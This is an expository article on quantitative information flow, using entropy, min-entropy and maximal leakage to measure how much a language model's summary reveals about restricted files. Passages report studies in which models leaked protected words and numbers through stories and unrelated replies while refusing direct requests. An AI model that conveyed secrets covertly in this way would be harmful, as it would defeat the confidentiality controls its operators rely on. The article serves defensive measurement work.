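# Quantitative information flow: measuring what a model-written summary reveals about restricted documents

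## Restricted documents, summaries and leakage in bits

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures, in bits, how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about data the system should protect. One bit is the information a person gains from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers looked equally likely. Researchers built the theory for ordinary programs and statistical databases, but it also applies when a language model reads restricted documents and writes a summary for someone who isn't cleared to see them. Whoever runs such a system needs to know how much of the restricted content the summary reveals.

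Few useful systems meet the strict requirement of zero leakage, which security researchers call noninterference and which means that changing the secret must change nothing an outsider can observe. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2002), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Leakage of Confidential Data*, start with the password check, where every failed attempt rules out one candidate password. A check that responded identically to right and wrong passwords would leak nothing but would be useless. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) note in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that statistical databases have the same problem, because their purpose is to release figures derived from confidential entries.

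A summary that is the same whatever the file contains tells the reader nothing about it. Letting the summary vary with only the unprotected part of the file works when that part is independent of the protected part, which is unlikely in real documents. Suppose a reader may know the timetable of a deal but not its price, and already knows that the buyer allows eight extra weeks for regulators whenever the price passes a billion. An accurate timetable then reveals something about the price, even though nobody has made a mistake. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Alvim and colleagues cite Cynthia Dwork's proof that no useful database can satisfy this, because there is always some prior knowledge that, combined with the database's answers, reveals something about an individual.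 It is therefore more practical to measure how much a summary leaks than to require that it leak nothing.

### Secrets, outputs and channels

Suppose a company has a merger file that gives the target (one of 64 firms), the price (one of 1,024 values), whether the company plans layoffs, and a timetable. A reader cleared to see only the timetable receives a summary of 200 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

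The secret, X, is the restricted content whose leakage is being measured. Here it is the combination of target, price and layoffs, though an analyst could also choose the layoffs alone. The output, Y, is everything the reader observes, here the text of the summary. The prior is the probability the reader assigns to each possible secret before seeing the output. In the merger file, the three facts are independent and every value of each fact is equally likely, so the prior is uniform over 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 possible secrets.

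Between secret and output stands the channel, the table of probabilities p(y|x) that output y appears when the secret is x. It has a row for each secret and a column for each output, and every row sums to 1. Boreale (2013), in *An introduction to Quantitative Information Flow (QIF)*, writes out the table for a checker with four possible PINs, of which the program accepts only the last: three rows put probability 1 on "no" and one row puts it on "yes". That channel is deterministic. Alvim and colleagues give a small one with chance in it:

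| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

If the reader initially gives each secret a probability of 1/3, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after each output. After y₁, they are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₃. After y₄, the reader knows the secret is x₂, because only x₂ can produce that output. Both y₂ and y₃ lead to 3/5 for x₂ and 2/5 for x₃, because their columns are proportional, so they count as the same output when measuring leakage. Two versions of a summary can therefore be equivalent in this sense even if every sentence is worded differently, and a difference of a single comma may be enough to make them not equivalent.

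### Entropy and mutual information

The measure of uncertainty comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The Shannon entropy of a secret is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

with the sum running over all possible secrets. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a person who always bets on heads is seldom surprised. When all of N values are equally likely the formula reduces to log₂ N, which gives the merger file 6 bits for the target, 10 for the price and 1 for the layoffs. Independent facts add, so the total is 17 bits. These numbers belong to the prior as much as to the file: a reader of the financial press who already put half the probability on one firm, and spread the rest evenly over the other 63, would have only about 4 bits left to learn about the target.

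Mutual information is the average fall in that uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the reader sees the output, averaged over outputs according to how often each occurs. In the words of a lecture slide from Aarhus University (2025), initial uncertainty equals information leaked plus remaining uncertainty. In the table above the reader begins with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and 0.86 remain on average, so the channel leaks 0.72.

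In a simple example of the formula, a witness reports a fair coin toss that the listener cannot see, and gets the result wrong with probability δ. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* (2016) show that the report carries 1 − h(δ) bits, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. A witness who is wrong one time in ten gives 0.53 bits, and one who is wrong half the time gives none. A witness who is always wrong gives the full bit, because the listener can reverse every report.

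That last case occurs in practice. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, asked them for a short story, and had a second model guess which of two stories was written with a given secret word. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told to avoid anything associated with its word, the guesser was right in only 8.8% of trials, against 50% by chance, because the model avoided the word so thoroughly that the avoidance gave it away. By the coin formula, this leaks about 0.57 bits per trial to anyone who knows to reverse the guesser's answers.

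Mutual information is zero exactly when output and secret are independent, which for a channel means that the rows for all secrets the reader thinks possible are identical. Holtzman and West found something close to this with short jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and guessers scored near 50%, which Holtzman and West report as zero leakage. I(X;Y) is a stricter test than their guesser, though. The other four words all got a different joke, about a library. If that split were stable, a reader who knew of it would learn about 0.84 of the word's 3.9 bits from the joke. With only one joke per word, the split could just as well be chance.

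Mutual information is an average, so it can hide differences between outputs. In Boreale's PIN example, the prior uncertainty is 2 bits and the leakage is 0.81 bits, but a "yes" reveals both bits and a "no" reveals only 0.42. A particular output can even raise the reader's uncertainty, although the average uncertainty over all outputs cannot rise. For example, a reader who was 75% sure of layoffs before reading the summary and 50% sure afterward has gone from 0.81 bits of uncertainty to 1.

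One theorem does a great deal of work in this field. The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on the secret only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A translation of the summary, a shortened version, and another model's guess are each a Z in this sense, so none of them can add information about the secret. An editor who has never seen the merger file can lower the leakage by cutting sentences but cannot raise it. The inequality also separates the information a text contains from what a given reader gets out of it. Holtzman and West had DeepSeek V3.2 guess the words behind its own stories, and it was right 78% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 87% of the time with the same stories, so it recovered more of the information even though the stories leaked the same amount in both cases.

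The condition "only through Y" excludes an editor who consults the merger file while revising, and a reader who has a second source. Suppose, for example, that the output is 0 when the layoffs bit matches a fair coin toss recorded elsewhere, and 1 when it does not. The output alone is independent of the layoffs bit and leaks nothing, but a reader who also has the record of the toss learns the whole bit. Any figure for leakage therefore depends on what else the reader is assumed to have.

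### A language model as a channel

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then samples, drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

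A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. The system divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values below 1 make likely tokens likelier and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. If those four words were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lower "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most likely token.

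For a summary, the text in front of the model consists of the prompt (the instructions, written c below) and the restricted file x. The probability of a whole summary y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the last being a stop marker, is the product

p(y|x) = p(y₁|c,x) × p(y₂|c,x,y₁) × … × p(yₙ|c,x,y₁,…,yₙ₋₁).

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a map from a prompt and a context to a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, this map is a channel table in which each context has a row and each entry is the probability of a response given that context. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the model version produces a different channel with its own leakage.

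The table for the merger file has 131,072 rows and, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ columns, which is far too many to write out. In their textbook chapter *Composition of channels* (2020), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues remark that finding the right channel for a system is often hard. A language model's channel is explicitly defined, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute a single entry, but summing over all outputs is infeasible. The individual entries are also tiny, but a reader's inference depends on their relative sizes within a column. If a summary has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ under one file and 2⁻²⁰³ under another, it is eight times as likely under the first, and a reader who can work that out will multiply the odds of the first file against the second by eight.

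Raising the temperature can increase or decrease leakage, even though sampling adds randomness unrelated to the secret. Suppose the layoffs affect a single choice in the summary, between "staff" and "teams". If the model gives "staff" a probability of 0.6 when the company plans layoffs and 0.4 when it does not, the word leaks 0.03 bits at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it leaks the full bit, because the model always writes "staff" when layoffs are planned and "teams" when they are not. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.6, the word leaks 0.09 bits at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0, where the model writes "staff" in both cases.

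Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes commercial services whose answers also vary at temperature 0. The main cause, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also explains, is that a server processes requests from different users in batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. An analyst who assumes that each file has exactly one possible summary may therefore be working with a slightly different channel from the one the reader observes.

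A model can leak a secret without stating it. The secret word never appeared in Holtzman and West's stories, yet guessers matched word to story in up to 79% of trials. One model whose secret word was "violin" wrote about a stringed instrument of amber-coloured wood. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a number, then sent them ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight refused every direct request for the number, but a decoder trained on each model could extract information about it from the replies to the unrelated requests. It recovered two-digit numbers without error for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers exactly in 82% of cases for Opus. A two-digit number holds 6.6 bits, slightly more than the identity of the merger target.

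It is unclear how far these results apply to summaries. The number experiments were a best case for the attacker, who knew the number's length and could choose among prompts and collect several replies. The models' instructions also named the value to protect. Even so, two of the eight models leaked nothing above chance once the number had four digits. Holtzman and West's secrets were single words, and the form of the text made a large difference. When they asked for a five-paragraph essay instead of a story, results for four of their five main models fell to about chance. A summary of a timetable leaves a writer less freedom than a story does, so it would probably leak less through theme and imagery. However, the model has to read the restricted file closely to write the summary, and the file is full of related facts.

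### From program analysis to Smith's objection

Shannon developed his measures to study communication, where the aim is to get information through. Clark and colleagues trace their use for confidentiality back to Dorothy Denning's 1982 textbook, in which she calculated the leakage of a few program fragments, and to work by Jonathan Millen in 1987 and James Gray in 1991 that connected channel capacity and noninterference to the security of whole systems. Clark and colleagues added a set of rules that a machine could apply line by line to the text of a program to calculate limits on its leakage. They classed the variables an attacker can see as low-security and the rest as high-security, and defined leakage as the mutual information between the high-security inputs and a low-security output, given the low-security inputs.

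Clark and colleagues studied tiny programs with no loops. One program tests whether a secret 32-bit number is zero and records the answer in a public variable. It leaks about 8 billionths of a bit, because the answer is almost always no. (The paper prints a value a hundred times larger, but its formula gives this one.) They then rewrote the program so that it behaved identically but copied the secret into the public variable when the secret was zero. Their rules could now establish only that the leakage was between 0 and 32 bits, although the actual leakage had not changed.

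Their programs were also deterministic, which makes the arithmetic simpler than for a language model. When the secret and the public inputs completely determine the output, the leakage is the entropy of the output given the public inputs. For a model that samples, one must subtract the randomness of the sampling, H(Y|X), which takes work to estimate.

Clark and colleagues used a result of James Massey's to explain why entropy matters. If n bits of uncertainty remain, an attacker who tries the candidates one by one, starting with the most likely, needs at least ¼ × 2ⁿ + 1 guesses on average. That means at least 32,769 guesses for the untouched merger file, which has 17 bits of uncertainty, and at least 8,193 for a summary that always leaves 15 of those bits. By the late 2000s most researchers in the field had adopted Shannon's measures as its foundation. Geoffrey Smith of Florida International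 University objected in 2009, and in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (2011) he maintains that these measures give poor security guarantees, because a secret can have very large entropy and an attacker can still guess it on the first try.

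## Choosing a measure of leakage

Smith made the objection in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) with two short programs. Each takes a secret 64-bit number, with every value equally likely. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The nine-bit program always prints the last nine bits.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information is the entropy of the output, which is 9 bits for the nine-bit program and (7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × 64 = 8.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program. By this measure the all-or-nothing program is slightly safer, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, so a reader with a single guess succeeds with probability at least 1/8. The nine-bit program leaves 55 bits unknown, so the same reader would succeed with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, about one in 36 quadrillion. A language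 model that usually writes a harmless summary but occasionally copies out the file would behave like the all-or-nothing program.

Someone who has only the mutual information could try to turn it into a guessing probability with Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum on the chance that a single guess fails:

P(error) ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂(N − 1),

where N is the number of possible secrets. For the all-or-nothing program this limits the reader's success to 14.3%, close to the true 12.5%. For the nine-bit program it gives a limit of 15.6%, which is correct but useless. Smith points out that no general improvement is possible, because the all-or-nothing program already comes so near the limit. If about 55 bits of uncertainty remain, the reader's chance could be anything from negligible to roughly one in seven.

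### When mutual information fits

The ranking of the two programs reverses for a reader who can check each guess and keeps guessing until one is right. That reader needs about 2⁵⁴ guesses on average after the nine-bit program, and about 390 times as many after the all-or-nothing program, because seven times in eight the reader has learned almost nothing from it. Mutual information therefore ranks the programs correctly for this kind of brute-force search.

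Shannon entropy also suits a reader who can ask questions. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) interprets it as roughly the average number of yes/no questions of the form "is the secret in this group?" needed to find the secret, if each question splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible. A journalist with a few sources willing to answer questions is in about this position. A summary that leaks 3 bits about a merger target saves the journalist about three questions.

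A trader deciding how much to bet on each possible target wants accurate probabilities more than a single best guess. *Tunable measures for information leakage* covers both aims with a family of measures that has an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 1, the reader is refining a belief, and the measure is mutual information. As α goes to infinity, the reader is guessing the most likely value, and the measure approaches maximal leakage, defined below.

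Mutual information has two practical advantages as well. It adds up exactly over several summaries:

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁),

where the last term is what the second summary reveals to someone who has already read the first. It is also comparatively easy to estimate, because it is the average of log₂(p(y|x)/p(y)) over secrets and outputs drawn as they would really occur. An analyst who can compute those two probabilities can average over a sample. Measures that take a maximum over all secrets may depend heavily on a few files that never turn up in the sample. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between Shannon entropy and Smith's alternative as a long-standing debate in the field.

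### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative starts from the probability of a correct guess. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that the reader names it in one try, and the best strategy is to name the likeliest value:

V(X) = max p(x), with the maximum over x.

After reading output y, the reader names whichever secret is now likeliest. Averaged over outputs, the chance of success is

V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x).

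Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)).

A leak of 3 bits therefore means that the reader's chance of guessing the secret in one try has gone up eightfold. For a deterministic program and a uniform prior, the chance is multiplied by the number of different outputs. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ outputs, so it leaks 9 bits as before, and the all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1, so it leaks about 61. Smith also works through an election in which the system announces only how many voters chose candidate A. With six voters there are seven possible tallies, so the chance of naming everyone's vote correctly rises from 1/64 to 7/64, a leak of 2.8 bits.

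Vulnerability is defined for a single guess, but it also bounds the risk from several, because a reader with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability. If a practical number of guesses is dangerous, the vulnerability must already be fairly high.

Min-entropy leakage can still be the same for programs that carry different risks. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always prints everything except the last three bits. Both leak about 61 bits of min-entropy. A reader with eight guesses always finds the secret after the second program runs, but fails most of the time after the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, though, the all-or-nothing program might be more dangerous, because its reader knows when a guess is safe.

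Smith also worried about repeated observations. Learning whether the secret equals some value v leaks 1 bit of min-entropy, and so does learning whether it is at most v. But with the merger file's 131,072 possible secrets, seventeen well-chosen comparisons identify the secret, while seventeen equality tests give the reader only a 0.014% chance of guessing it. Mutual information distinguishes the two kinds of test after a single use, with 1 bit for a comparison that halves the possibilities and 0.00014 bits for an equality test.

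### A channel worked by hand

Suppose the merger target is one of four equally likely firms. A and B are banks, C is an insurer and D is a manufacturer. The summary never names the target, but its wording suggests a bank, suggests an insurer or is neutral, with these probabilities:

| | "bank" | "insurer" | "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
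| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging each column over the four firms gives the probability of each output: 0.4 for "bank", 0.2 for "insurer" and 0.4 for "neutral". Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new probabilities for the firms. After "bank", A and B each have probability 1/2. After "insurer", C is certain. After "neutral", D has probability 5/8 and A, B and C have 1/8 each.

For mutual information, the starting entropy is 2 bits. The remaining entropy is 1 bit after "bank", 0 after "insurer" and 3 × (1/8) × 3 + (5/8) log₂(8/5) = 1.55 after "neutral". The average is

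0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.55 = 1.02,

which leaves a leakage of 0.98 bits.

For min-entropy leakage, the reader's chance starts at 1/4. It becomes 1/2, 1 or 5/8 depending on the output, and the average is

0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 5/8 = 0.65.

The ratio is 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6, so the leakage is log₂ 2.6 = 1.38 bits. Much of this comes from "neutral", even though the word sounds uninformative. It accounts for 0.25 of the 0.65 because D always produces it and the other firms seldom do.

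### Gain functions and g-leakage

Naming the firm exactly may not be what the reader wants. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a way to describe other aims, such as guessing part of a secret, a value close to it, or the secret itself within a few tries. A gain function g(w,x) assigns a score to each possible guess w when the secret is x. The reader chooses the guess with the best expected score, so vulnerability becomes

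V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w,x)

before the output, and

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x)

after it. The g-leakage is log₂(V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)). A gain of 1 for naming the secret and 0 for anything else gives back min-entropy leakage.

Suppose the reader of the four-firm summary only wants to know the industry. Beforehand, the best guess is "bank", with a 1/2 chance of being right. After reading "bank" or "insurer", the reader is certain, and after "neutral" the best guess is "manufacturer", with a chance of 5/8. The average chance of guessing correctly after reading the summary is 0.85, so the g-leakage is log₂ 1.7 = 0.77 bits. For a reader who still wants to know the firm but gets two guesses, the chance of being right rises from 1/2 to 0.9, a leakage of 0.85 bits. The same summary therefore leaks different amounts depending on what the reader wants to know and how many guesses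 they get.

Alvim and colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that every measure of vulnerability that is continuous and convex (roughly, one that cannot fall on average when the reader learns something) can be expressed using a gain function. Shannon entropy also fits this framework if the reader assigns a probability to every possible secret and is penalized more the lower the probability given to the true one. Choosing a measure therefore mostly means deciding what the reader wants.

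A poorly chosen measure can hide a serious leak. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) discuss a system that tosses a coin and prints a secret string of random bits either unchanged or with every bit flipped. If the gain is the share of bits that the reader guesses correctly, the measured leakage is zero, because the expected share is one half with or without the output. Yet a reader who sees the output can guess the whole string with probability 1/2 in one attempt and with certainty in two.

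### Leakage under any prior

An analyst often knows neither what the reader believes nor what the reader wants. A capacity deals with the unknown prior by taking the largest leakage that any prior could produce. Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information:

C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum over all priors.

In the four-firm channel it is 1.05 bits, reached when a reader assigns about 32% to A and B combined, 32% to C and 35% to D.

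Shannon capacity clearly distinguishes the two programs in Smith's example. For a deterministic program, it equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so it is 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the nine-bit program. Smith proved that Shannon capacity equals min-entropy leakage for deterministic programs with a uniform prior, but he called the result curious and noted that it does not hold for programs that use randomness.

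A sampling language model is one of those. In the earlier example, where layoffs raised the probability of "staff" from 0.4 to 0.6, the Shannon capacity is 0.03 bits. But the reader's chance of guessing correctly about the layoffs in one try rises from 50% to 60%, which is 0.26 bits of min-entropy leakage. As Issa and colleagues explain, Shannon capacity concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably. A reader of the summary can benefit from guessing right somewhat more often, even without that reliability.

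Min-capacity, which other authors call maximal leakage, is the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. The uniform prior always attains it, and the formula is short:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x).

One adds up the largest entry in each column of the channel table and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. For the four firms, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, which gives 1.38 bits. This equals the min-entropy leakage because the prior was already uniform.

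The formula is important because of a theorem that Alvim and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem. Min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function that never goes below zero. The proof takes only two steps. In the expression for V_g(X|Y), replace every entry p(y|x) with the largest entry in its column. Since no gain is negative, this can only raise the total. All secrets now give each output equally strongly, so the output no longer affects which guess is best, and the reader does exactly as well as before reading, multiplied by the sum of the column maxima:

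V_g(X|Y) ≤ (Σ_y max_x p(y|x)) × V_g(X).

Issa and colleagues reached the same quantity from another direction. They assumed that the reader wants to guess some U, which may be any function of the secret, including one that involves chance, and that the analyst doesn't know which. Maximal leakage is then the largest possible increase in the probability of guessing U correctly, expressed in bits. If it is ℓ bits, then for every such U

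P(correct after reading) ≤ 2^ℓ × P(correct before reading).

With a maximal leakage of 0.1 bits, the summary can multiply a reader's chance of guessing correctly by at most 1.07. A 50% chance of being right about layoffs could rise to at most 53.6%, and a 1 in 64 chance of naming the target could rise to about 1 in 60. The bound also covers correlated facts that the file never mentions, as long as the summary depends on them only through the file. It stays the same if the reader picks the question after seeing the summary, has several guesses or only needs to come close.

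A cancer test from the 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues shows why the choice of U matters. The test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and 1 person in 125 has cancer. The best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, but the min-capacity is log₂(0.90 + 0.93) = 0.87 bits. Now suppose the test subject is one of 125 named people, exactly one of whom has cancer, and a reader who knows which one has it wants to identify the subject. Without the result, the reader guesses correctly with probability 1/125. With it, the reader names the person with cancer after a positive result and any of the others after a negative one, which succeeds with probability 1.83/125, so the leakage is the full 0.87 bits. Issa and colleagues use the same device, which they call shattering, to prove that the bound is exact by breaking the more likely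 secrets into pieces until all the pieces are about equally likely.

This is a reason to distrust a min-entropy leakage of zero for a restricted file. After reading a revealing summary, a reader may think layoffs many times more likely than before but still very unlikely.

Min-capacity is never smaller than mutual information. In the "staff" example it is nine times as large, and Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information bounds it in every case. A small min-capacity is therefore a much stronger guarantee than a small mutual information, and correspondingly harder to obtain.

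### Ratios and differences

All the guessing-based measures so far use the ratio between the reader's chances of success before and after seeing the output. Alvim and colleagues (2014) show what this ratio can miss, using a database of 1,000 users, each with a random ten-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user, picked at random. For a reader who wants the entire database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For a reader who wants any one user's password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but only the second reader has gained anything useful.

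Additive leakage is the difference instead of the ratio:

V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X).

The difference is less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for the whole database and about 0.999 for a single password. If the gain function is in dollars, the difference is the amount a reader can expect to make from the summary, which can be compared with the cost of obtaining it. But the difference also has a weakness, because it ignores the starting value. Increases from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.000001 to 0.300001 are both 0.3, although the second is far more alarming. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that leakage is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

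Some aims require the difference rather than the ratio. Suppose the reader of the four-firm summary gains 1 by naming the target, loses 1 by naming the wrong firm and may decline to guess. Before seeing the summary, the reader does best to decline, for a score of 0. Afterward, the reader should name C on seeing "insurer" and D on seeing "neutral", for an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (5/8 − 3/8) = 0.3. The additive leakage is therefore 0.3, but the ratio is undefined because its denominator is 0. The Miracle Theorem doesn't apply either, because one of the gains is negative.

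The largest difference over all priors is harder to find than the largest ratio. For one exact guess, it always occurs when the reader considers some group of secrets equally likely and has ruled out the rest, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of secrets. Alvim and colleagues proved that deciding whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With four firms, it is easy to check every group. The largest gain is for a reader who has ruled out one of the banks, whose chance of guessing correctly rises by 0.53, from 1/3 to 0.87. For larger problems, Issa and colleagues give a simple limit on the gain. If maximal leakage is ℓ bits, the chance of guessing anything correctly rises by at most 1 − 2^−ℓ. This limit is 0.62 for the four firms and 0.07 for a channel with a maximal leakage of 0.1 bits.

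### Scoring one summary

Averages over outputs are less helpful to a reviewer who has one finished summary on the screen and must decide whether to release it. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define a measure for that situation. The pointwise maximal leakage of output y is

ℓ(y) = log₂ max_x p(x|y)/p(x) = log₂ max_x p(y|x)/p(y).

Pointwise maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which a particular summary raises the probability of any secret. If the summary is eight times as likely under the file that makes it most probable as it is on average over the reader's prior, it leaks 3 bits. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this leakage also limits how much the summary can improve the reader's chance of guessing any function of the secret, or the reader's expected score under any non-negative gain function.

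For the four firms, "bank" leaks 1 bit, because the probability of A rises from 1/4 to 1/2. "Insurer" leaks 2 bits and "neutral" leaks 1.32. Averaging the factors, 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.5, gives 2.6 again. Maximal leakage is always the logarithm of this average, so it can stay small even when a rare output fully reveals the secret. Saeidian and colleagues compare two channels with three equally likely secrets and a maximal leakage of 1 bit each. In one, every output leaks exactly 1 bit, while in the other, an output that occurs one time in six identifies the secret and leaks 1.58 bits.

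Unlike the fall in entropy, the pointwise measure cannot be negative. The reader who went from 75% sure of layoffs to 50% sure became more uncertain, but the probability of no layoffs doubled, so the summary leaked 1 bit. The measure can still fall as the reader sees more evidence. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, describe a survey about criminal records that flips each answer with probability 1/6, in a population where half have a record. A "no" makes the reader 5/6 sure that the person has no record, which is a leak of 0.74 bits. If a second, independently flipped answer is "yes", the reader is back to 50% sure that the person has a record, so the two answers together leak nothing.

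This measure is more precise, but it again depends on the reader's prior. If the reader had thought C only 1% likely, "insurer" would leak 6.6 bits instead of 2. Min-capacity, by contrast, needs only a list of the secrets that the reader considers possible.

*Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) uses the strictest rule based on pointwise scores, which caps the leakage of every possible output. This rules out some useful systems, such as a password check, because the rare "yes" reveals the whole password. Smith had made the same complaint about an earlier worst-case measure, under which a password check scored no better than printing the password. Saeidian and colleagues also define a looser rule, which requires the leakage to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

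The looser rule has an odd flaw. A system that passes can fail after an edit that adds no information. The four-firm channel stays below 1.33 bits with probability 0.8, since only "insurer" exceeds that. Suppose an editor who knows nothing about the target changes a random quarter of the "bank" summaries to "insurer". The word "insurer" is now less reliable and leaks only 1.42 bits, but that is still above 1.33, and the word now appears 30% of the time. The channel therefore stays below 1.33 bits with probability 0.7, and the system fails. Saeidian and colleagues propose a stricter version, event maximal leakage, under which such editing cannot make a passing system fail.

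Blocking summaries with high scores can also leak information, because a missing summary is itself an output. A filter set at 1.5 bits would stop only the "insurer" summaries, so a reader who received nothing would know that the target was C, a leakage of 2 bits. Replacing each blocked summary with a neutral one would be better. "Neutral" would then leak 0.74 bits and "bank" 1 bit, and the min-capacity of the whole channel would fall from 1.38 bits to 0.85.

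### Which figure to report

Taylor and colleagues stress that no measure can be best for every application. The table gives the results for the four firms and shows when each measure is preferable.

| Measure | Four firms | Question it answers | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.98 bits | How far does uncertainty fall on average? | The reader can keep guessing or asking, or leakage must add up over many summaries |
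| Shannon capacity | 1.05 bits | How far could it fall under any prior? | Someone might use the summaries to send messages deliberately |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1.38 bits | By what factor does one guess improve? | One correct guess does the damage and the prior is known |
| g-leakage | 0.77 bits for the industry | By what factor does the best expected score improve? | The reader's aim is known and is not an exact guess |
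| Min-capacity | 1.38 bits | What is the largest factor for any prior and any non-negative gain? | Neither the prior nor the aim is known |
| Additive leakage | 0.40 for one guess | How much probability or money does the reader gain? | Costs and benefits matter, or wrong guesses carry a penalty |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | 1, 2 or 1.32 bits | How much does this text reveal? | Someone must decide whether to release one summary |

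The choice of measure can change the result by orders of magnitude. Suppose a model summarizing the merger file writes the same stock paragraph 99.9% of the time, and in the remaining 0.1% copies out the target, the price and the layoffs. The mutual information is 0.017 bits. The min-capacity is log₂(0.999 + 131,072 × 0.001), or 7.0 bits. The chance of guessing the full secret in one try rises from 0.0008% to 0.1%, which is a large relative increase but a small absolute one. The pointwise leakage is 0 bits for the stock paragraph and 17 bits for the copy. A company that released 10,000 such summaries, each of a different file, should expect about ten of them to reveal the full secret. It could calculate this from the pointwise scores and their frequencies, but not from the mutual information or the min-capacity alone.

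## Defining the secret, the reader and what the summary may say

For the four-firm channel, the secrets, the prior and the three possible outputs were given. For a real summarizer, the analyst has to choose them before calculating anything, and each choice can change the result by several bits. Fairoze and colleagues express these choices as a game. A challenger draws a context for the model, an attacker picks prompts from an allowed set and reads the sampled replies, and the attacker then answers a yes/no question about the context. The attacker's success rate is undefined until the analyst fixes the range of contexts, the allowed prompts, what the attacker can see, and the question.

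### Document, field or yes/no fact

Suppose the 64 possible merger targets fall into eight sectors of eight firms, and the summary always names the sector, as in "the target is a regional bank". The leakage depends on what the analyst counts as the secret:

| Secret | Uncertainty before | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Target, price and layoffs together | 17 bits | 3 bits |
| Target | 6 bits | 3 bits |
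| Whether the target is a regional bank | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Whether the target is one particular regional bank | 0.12 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Layoffs | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A company could truthfully report that this summary reveals 18% of the restricted information, half of the target's identity, or all of the answer to the question about regional banks.

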